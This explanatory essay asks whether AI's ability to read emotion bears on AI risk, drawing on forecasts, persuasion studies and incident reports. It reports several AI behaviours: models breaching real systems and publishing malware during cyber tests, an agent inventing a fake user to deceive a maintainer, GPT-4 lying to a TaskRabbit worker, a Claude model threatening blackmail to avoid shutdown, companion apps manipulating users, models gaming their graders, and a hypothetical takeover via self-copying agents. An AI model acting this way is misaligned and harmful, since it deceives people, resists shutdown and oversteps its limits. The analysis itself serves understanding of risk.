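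Erdil (2024), then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, worked this out in more detail in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while describing the connections in a brain would take something like 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have written particular skills into the brain connection by connection. It must have improved the way the brain learns, along with the eyes, ears and muscles that supply its data. Erdil concluded that a skill should be hard for machines if it is old and if being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Such skills look easy because nearly everyone is good at them, while mathematics looks harder because the best mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as ordinary ones.

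Reading emotion is hard to place in this scheme. Erdil thinks basic communication faced little selection for most of its history, because a good communicator gains little among animals that communicate badly. Spotting a rival's anger seems different, since it would help an animal even if no others in its group could do it. By Erdil's criteria, reading emotion should therefore be hard for machines, yet models do it as well as people on many photographs. Either the criteria are unreliable or photographs capture only the easy part of the skill.

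Moravec's forecast shows why sceptics and alarmists can both use the observation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compares human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and "social interaction" among the highest peaks, beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination. A sceptic can point out that the peaks are still dry, but Moravec expected the water to cover them too "within another half century", by about 2048.

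That date came from hardware. Moravec estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS (a thousand million instructions per second) to do the work of a human retina, and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

If the trends of the 1990s continued, home computers would have that much power before 2030. The estimate is based on the assumption that machines will master social skills, like other tasks, once they are powerful enough. It does not address emotion specifically.

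The order in which machines acquire abilities can also be a reason for alarm. If theorem proving and research are easier for them than social skills, machines could become superb researchers long before they are good company. In 2024, Erdil listed work that machines would take over relatively early. The list includes software engineering and the reasoning parts of mathematics and science, AI research among them. It also includes substantial parts of senior management, because people differ so much in how well they do it. Both Erdil and O'Shaughnessy argued from what comes naturally to people, but O'Shaughnessy had reached the opposite conclusion about much the same job, naming leadership as one of the qualities that would be hardest to copy.

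The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true at all. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan points out that nobody has ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. There are four kinds of task, and AI researchers talk mostly about two of them:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | playing soccer |
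| Hard for people | searching the web | predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and machines are too dull to discuss, and tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work. That leaves tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as soccer and web search, and anyone who looks only at those will find that people and machines have opposite strengths. Narayanan concludes that this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, can't predict which abilities will come next, and that it has made people too alarmed about reasoning and too comfortable about robots. The same selection could distort judgments about how well machines read emotion, since people remember the chatbot that missed an obvious joke but don't remark on the thousands of smiles a camera detects correctly.

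### Whether present failure predicts slow progress

Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning began to sharply improve machines' ability to recognize objects. As Narayanan notes, researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, and were waiting for suitable hardware. Nobody could have predicted the improvement from the failures of 1988 or even 2010.

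O'Shaughnessy's comparison with driving is also out of date. In 2023 self-driving cars were an example of an investment that had not paid off, but in January 2026 Narayanan described them as already on the road and much safer than human drivers.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3, in which players must work out the rules and goals of small game-like environments without instructions. According to the foundation's launch paper, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. It would have been natural to conclude that machines were nowhere near a basic human ability, an inference with almost exactly the same form as the yardstick argument.

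By November, eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of the test and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. The gap between Astra's two scores is also a reason for caution about early failures, since some come from how researchers connect a model to a test.

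ARC-AGI-3 is a counterexample to the general rule that a skill which is easy for people and nearly absent from machines must be decades away, though it doesn't prove that emotion reading will improve as quickly. To defend the third premise, a sceptic needs a reason to expect slow progress on emotion in particular.

Emotion benchmarks offer little help here, because hardly anyone has given the same test to successive generations of models. Slow improvement would also be hard to interpret, since unreliable labels can stop a score from rising even if a model gets better.

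### The sceptics' best reply

Sceptics can accept all of these scores and still deny that they measure what matters. A benchmark is fixed, so a developer can train for it, but conditions in the real world change. Narayanan gives the example of IBM's Watson, which excelled in narrow demonstrations and failed in real settings. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games because the rules are fixed and the winner is undisputed, but nobody can write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which were good.

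One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, objected more bluntly, "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel largely agrees about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But Patel replies that AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. If AI gets good at that research, Patel expects the resulting systems to improve in every area, just as a network design that engineers invented for translation also turned out to work for images.

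Cindy Wu, another critic, thinks this skips the hard part. Before anyone can improve a score, they have to turn a vague idea into a test that a machine can't pass by taking shortcuts, and Wu thinks this is most of the work of building general AI.

Emotion reading is a good example of Wu's problem. Models have done well at recognizing perceived emotion, which is measured by agreement with onlookers. Felt emotion can be checked only against what people are willing to report. A program can try a billion proofs overnight, but it can't have a billion quarrels with real people and learn how each of them felt. This is a better reason to expect slow progress than machines' poor performance today, because it explains why that performance would stay poor.

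The argument applies to only some of the skills involved in social interaction, though. Models already outscore people on written questions about how to calm a colleague or what someone will feel when a bad boss leaves.

If machines are slow to gain social skill because nobody can check it automatically, the same obstacle does not apply to skills that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and perhaps AI research. The reply therefore gives a sceptic good grounds for saying that machines will not soon match the whole range of human ability, but it also suggests that some abilities will arrive much earlier than social skill. The yardstick argument works only if all of them arrive late.

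Narayanan also replies that new technology spreads slowly, whichever abilities come first. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo, the self-driving car company, was testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. This argument is strong for jobs but weaker for loss of control, which could begin inside a single company. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from 16 November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why people might be unable to compete with or control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year.

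### Two forecasts from November 2026

Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is one of the more careful defenders of long timelines. Some of Erdil's reasoning resembles the argument from emotion recognition, but it uses better measures. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil pointed to slow progress in common sense, in acting independently and in routine physical tasks, and expected these to be harder than specialised skills like mathematics and coding. Failures in many everyday abilities are much better evidence than failure in one, since a single test can be odd or badly labelled.

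In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or roughly 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published by Patel (2026) on 27 November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These dates are medians, so Erdil thinks an earlier date is as likely as a later one.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Patel based this on the speed of progress in areas where computers can check the answers.

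The two forecasts are about a decade apart, though they describe slightly different events. Automating all work includes plumbing and surgery, which matching experts in every field might not. Erdil says the main disagreement is over a feedback loop in which better AI could find ways to get more out of the same computer chips, producing still better AI, until ten years of progress fit into perhaps six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project and the other guest, puts it above 50%. Whether machines can read faces hardly affects these odds, because the loop depends on AI's ability to do AI research.

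Even the longer forecast gives little support to the claim that danger is far off. Patel summarises Erdil's view as about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. The chance of disaster is a separate question, since Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well such systems would treat people. But someone who accepts Erdil's numbers can't treat the next few years as safe just because 2040 is the middle of the range.

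All of these are personal judgments, and predictions of when AI will reach human level have often been wrong, some too early and others too late. In 2015 Prescott cited a judge of an annual chatbot contest who thought human-like conversation was still decades away. Seven years later, ChatGPT was talking fluently to the public. Moravec's 1988 book, on the other hand, appeared nearly 25 years before computer vision began to improve rapidly.

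### Machines without a will

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machines cannot have a will. In an interview with Dormehl (2022), published in *Why AI will never rule the world*, Smith reasons that every AI system is mathematical and that nobody can model consciousness, will or intelligence mathematically, so no machine can have them. A machine without a will "cannot have an evil will", he says, so "there's nothing to be afraid of".

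It is doubtful that engineers must be able to model an ability before they can build it, because they can train a network to do something they can't describe in equations. In the same September 2022 interview, Landgrebe recalls telling customers that chatbots "won't work" because nobody could model conversation properly. ChatGPT, which was developed without such a model, came out two months later.

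Other writers argue that having a will requires having emotions. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Michael Shermer argues that a computer would need emotions to want to turn the world into paperclips. ITPro's columnist likewise writes that an AI without emotions can never have "its own interests or ambitions". Abbas Raza, in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), argues instead that AI lacks a purpose of its own, which only Darwinian evolution could supply. By contrast, Moravec expected in *The Universal Robot* that machines making more and more decisions for themselves would "slowly develop a volition".

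We can judge whether the machines could be dangerous without settling that dispute. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) answers Shermer by repeating the researcher Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. The missile measures where the heat is, compares this with its own course and corrects the difference until it hits. It pursues a goal in the only sense that matters for the safety of the people in the aircraft. Torres's other example, a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against the throttle, is weaker because the bulldozer does not steer around obstacles.

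Reinforcement learning, which researchers have used to improve a small face-reading model, does not require the model to feel anything about the rewards it receives. If developers specified the goal badly, a more capable system trained the same way could become very good at reaching one they did not intend.

Smith concedes that people can reasonably fear machines as they fear guns, because somebody with evil ends may be using them. This covers misuse but leaves out accidents, in which the developers mean well and the system does what its training rewarded instead of what they intended.

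## Whether AI needs to read emotion to do harm

How much an AI needs to read emotion to do harm depends on the kind of harm. A heat-seeking missile can kill people without reading their faces, but many harmful schemes work through people. A fraudster has to get someone to transfer money, and a spy has to get someone to hand over a file. The manipulation argument assumes that a dangerous AI would also have to work through people, and would fail if it could not tell what they felt.

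| Route to serious harm | What the system has to do | Reading faces or voices |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | find flaws in software, steal passwords | irrelevant to most steps, useful for tricking staff by phone |
| Help with weapons | supply knowledge, solve technical problems | irrelevant |
| Persuasion | change what people believe or do | unnecessary in text, probably useful in live conversation |
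| Loss of control | escape supervision, gain resources, resist being stopped | irrelevant to the technical steps, possibly useful where people stand in the way |

### Breaking into computers

An AI system that attacks software through flaws in the code gains nothing from reading faces. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It had described three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

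Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It set out to put a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Knowing how anyone felt would not have helped the model, because every obstacle was a website, a payment form or a login.

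Anthropic blames biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the task, neither of which is a lack of social skill. Mythos 5 showed the bias by repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not. When the researchers re-ran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged more often that real people might be harmed. It still mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreation of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

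These incidents show that a model can do real damage, but they fall well short of an attempted takeover. The models were instructed to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is still investigating.

A separate incident is more relevant to the manipulation argument because people stood in the AI's way. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 attempts at two cyber exercises in July 2026. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the activity as sustained and directed at real people and organisations. Field's *'Sock puppets'*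 (2026) recounts the best-known case from a lecture by Paul Christiano. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and when the project's human maintainer objected, the agent invented a second user who claimed that the request was reasonable.

The manipulation consisted entirely of written messages, so the agent had no face or voice to read. The attempts were unsuccessful and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026). Field, however, reports that the agent also broke into the maintainer's email, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's account. A defender of the manipulation argument could say that a more socially skilled agent would have succeeded, and the incident doesn't rule this out. The Record reported that AISI urged caution, noting that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

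Criminals who use AI also seem to rely mainly on its technical skills. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In an earlier assessment, it had expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps to find and exploit software flaws.

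Understanding people should help hackers most with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening a harmful file. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's data on 832 accounts that had misused its models, reports that 67.3% of them used AI to write malware, while the use of AI for phishing had fallen. The data cover only misuse of Anthropic's own models, which the most capable attackers may avoid because Anthropic can see how they are used.

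### Help with weapons

Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs to know which steps work and why a procedure has failed. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge in *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work, many of which require interpreting an image. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored about 44%.

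The test involves vision because it uses images from the laboratory, but it does not involve reading people's expressions. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a high score is far from sufficient. Some people would still use these models to try to make one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes biological misuse among its seven kinds of malicious activity.

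A weak AI system can also be dangerous when it is connected to weapons. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in *Noema* magazine in 2023 that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely, but that AI could still cause mass death by accident. Their example is a system connected to nuclear weapons that behaves unexpectedly, which they point out is more likely with a flawed, not very intelligent system than with a brilliant one.

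### Persuasion without a face

Of the ways AI could do harm, persuasion is the one where reading emotion ought to matter most. A good salesperson watches the customer and changes approach at the first sign of boredom or doubt. Text-only chatbots can't watch the people they talk to, so experiments with them show how persuasive a machine can be without that ability.

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement, and most then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved attitudes by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who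 had no such conversation.

The researchers also tested what made a model persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%. The best instruction, to give plenty of facts and evidence, increased it by 27%. Telling the model to draw people out and listen sympathetically first, a technique from doorstep campaigning, worked less well than just asking it to be persuasive. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims, so part of their success came from making many claims that people could not check during the conversation.

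An earlier experiment found that personal information mattered more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates with a clear winner. Without those facts, it had no reliable advantage over people. But the 900 participants were spread over several conditions, so the benefit of the personal facts is hard to estimate precisely. The much larger experiment is better evidence that the benefit is usually small.

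Knowing a participant's age is different from seeing them frown during an argument, and neither experiment tested whether seeing such reactions helps a model persuade. A system that could see when its arguments weren't working might persuade better than any of these models. But the results show that a model can change people's minds without seeing them.

Manipulating someone's emotions doesn't require detecting them either. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, and pretended to be a person with impaired vision. In another test the article describes, a Claude model threatened to reveal a man's extramarital affair if he shut it down. Language models are trained on many novels, from which they can learn that people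 tend to help the disabled and dread exposure.

### Companion apps that keep users talking

Companion apps let users talk with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial interest in long conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular apps. In about four out of ten, the companion answered the user's goodbye with an emotional appeal. It might express hurt that the user was leaving so soon, hint at something the user would miss, or write as though it were physically holding the user back.

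The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people sent up to 14 times as many messages when they received the most effective replies as when they received a neutral one. They stayed because they were curious, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The replies also made many of them feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that prolongs conversations this way may lose customers.

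The app only had to recognise the word "goodbye", not the user's mood, because the same reply could keep a lonely, amused or furious user talking. Better emotion reading would still make such apps more dangerous. An app with access to the user's voice could learn which appeals work on that person and stop just before they became annoyed enough to leave.

### Why some researchers expect danger soon

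Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto with what he called the most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would run things as humans do now, and someone trying to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

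If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the three-year risk at about 50%. He told Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His figures are rough personal estimates, and other well-informed people, such as Ege Erdil, forecast slower development.

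One of his reasons is that training reliably favors good work only when the people rating a model's answers can tell it from bad work. On harder tasks they can't always tell, and then an answer that merely looks right scores as well as one that is right. Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, warned that models are already learning to game their grading in this way. The result could be a very capable system with the wrong goals.

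The agent with the invented second user, which Christiano used as an illustration, is weak evidence for this particular cause because AISI ran it with some safety filters disabled and a model can behave badly for several reasons. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples of that reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it.

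His other reasons concern speed and security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development, which could quickly multiply the amount of research done. Companies might then want to slow down but be unable to. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. A company would gain little by pausing for safety if a rival could steal its technology and race ahead. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share that view.

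*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a takeover scenario that Christiano described to Patel. A large group of AI agents working inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and finally overthrow the government. No step in this outline requires reading a face or a voice. The agents would have to mislead the employees supervising them, but those employees would mostly be looking at text and code.

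The same is true of an older argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, which would be lethal. They do mention "deftly navigating social environments" among the abilities that companies want AI to have. Their argument concerns systems that surpass people at everything, which would include reading emotion, but the danger they describe comes from the systems' goals.

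Emotion reading could make the training problem worse, because a model that can tell from a user's voice whether an answer has pleased them has a new way to earn a high rating without being right. Progress in reading emotion would then be a reason for more concern, whereas the reassuring argument implies less.

### People are still in the way

The best argument against a near-term AI takeover is that AI needs people. Richards and colleagues note that people supply AI with energy, chips and network cables, and that a superintelligence would presumably know this and want to keep humanity alive. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories. Automating all of that would take a long time, partly because robotics progresses more slowly than software, and people would have a chance to intervene at each step.

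This is a good argument against early extinction, but Christiano's definition of a takeover does not require anyone to die. A system that depended on power-station workers could keep them at work by paying them, threatening them or controlling what they are told. People also disagree about how long this dependence will last. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks AI that could run its own mines, factories and robots without human help is almost imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen.

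AI's dependence on people is also why the manipulation argument still has some force. Richards and colleagues consider the objection that a superintelligence might talk people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They reply that the sensible response is to tackle the manipulation that AI already makes possible, through public education and detection software, much as companies train staff to spot phishing. This is sound advice for dealing with scams, but they offer no evidence that it would work against a far more capable persuader.

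Some deceptions would be hard to keep up without social skill. Persuading a general to disobey orders, or a team of engineers to ignore warning signs for a year, requires noticing doubts before they turn into accusations. The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about this, since each conversation lasted minutes and nobody had much to lose by changing their mind. But people are barely better than chance at telling lies from truths, and a machine that communicates in writing has no facial expressions to reveal a lie. Romance fraudsters already deceive people for months by text.

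In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40% of the immediate change in attitude remained a month later. The participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot, whereas most people can end the conversation. But *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20%, with no sign of fading after two months. Effects of this size could matter in a close election, but they are far too weak to make a particular person do a particular thing, which a takeover through manipulation would require.

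The other common reply, that the technology is not ready, has held up poorly. In July 2025 Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Constantin reports that sixteen months later Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The objection from physical dependence, which has nothing to do with emotion, has held up much better.

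### When the readings are right

Emotion reading can also do harm in its own right. Systems that misread people have already led to unfair treatment. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority called the use of AI to recognise emotions "dubious and risky" (AP, 2025). Its examples include analysing callers' voices during customer-service calls and measuring stress with watches.

Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, states in *Stellingen*, the propositions accompanying her doctoral thesis, that the ethical risks of emotion recognition come mainly from its potential future accuracy. In the thesis, *Emotional privacy*, she asks what would happen if the systems worked. *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (Universiteit Leiden, 2026) describes one of her scenarios. A surgeon arrives at a hospital to operate, and a system flags her as emotionally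 unstable. Her employer takes her aside and stops her from operating. Her divorce is proving hard and one of her children worries her too, but she has left all of that at home and insists that she can do her job. To return to the operating theatre, she has to explain her private life to her employer.

The system in this story may have read the surgeon's feelings correctly. The mistake, if there is one, comes afterwards, when the hospital treats distress as proof that she can't operate. Patients have an interest in being operated on by someone who can concentrate, and the hospital might reasonably want to know whether she can. But a test of concentration or steadiness would answer that question more directly, without exposing her divorce. Improving the emotion reading would not help, because the hospital lacks evidence of how distress affects this surgeon's work.

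Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, extends the argument to ordinary life. People use expressions to do things as well as to reveal what they feel. Someone who apologises while still irritated lowers their voice and looks contrite because they have decided to make peace and hope the irritation will pass. If a device detects the irritation and displays it to the other person, the apology may fail even though it was sincere. A doctor who hides fear to calm a patient and a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling pupil face the same problem. All of them rely on what Prégent calls epistemic friction, which means that others can't observe a feeling directly, so they have to interpret the expression and may have to ask about it.

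One could object that the same friction protects liars and bullies, and that some people would benefit from removing it. Prégent grants that the technology might help to detect neurological disorders early or help people who struggle to recognise emotions. These uses serve the person being read or a user with a disability, but she is most concerned about cases where whoever uses the technology has authority over the person being read, as the hospital does over its surgeon.

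Surveillance is the clearest case of such authority. In Universiteit Leiden's *AI and emotion recognition* (2025), Prégent lists border control, security, human resources and retail among the sectors interested in the technology, and mentions security companies that would like to flag people before they become aggressive. A government with accurate readings could go further and look for people who feel contempt during a leader's speech. At present, a citizen who keeps a straight face and says nothing is fairly safe. Accurate emotion reading would remove that protection, even if the AI stayed under human control and did exactly what the people in charge asked.

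These harms may not require the accuracy that Prégent imagines. Faces and voices are so loosely tied to feelings that no system may ever read emotion perfectly, but an imperfect one could still do harm if an employer or official trusts its output. A system that is right often enough to be trusted, but wrong about a minority of people, would expose the private feelings of those it reads correctly and leave the rest trying to prove that they don't feel what it reported.
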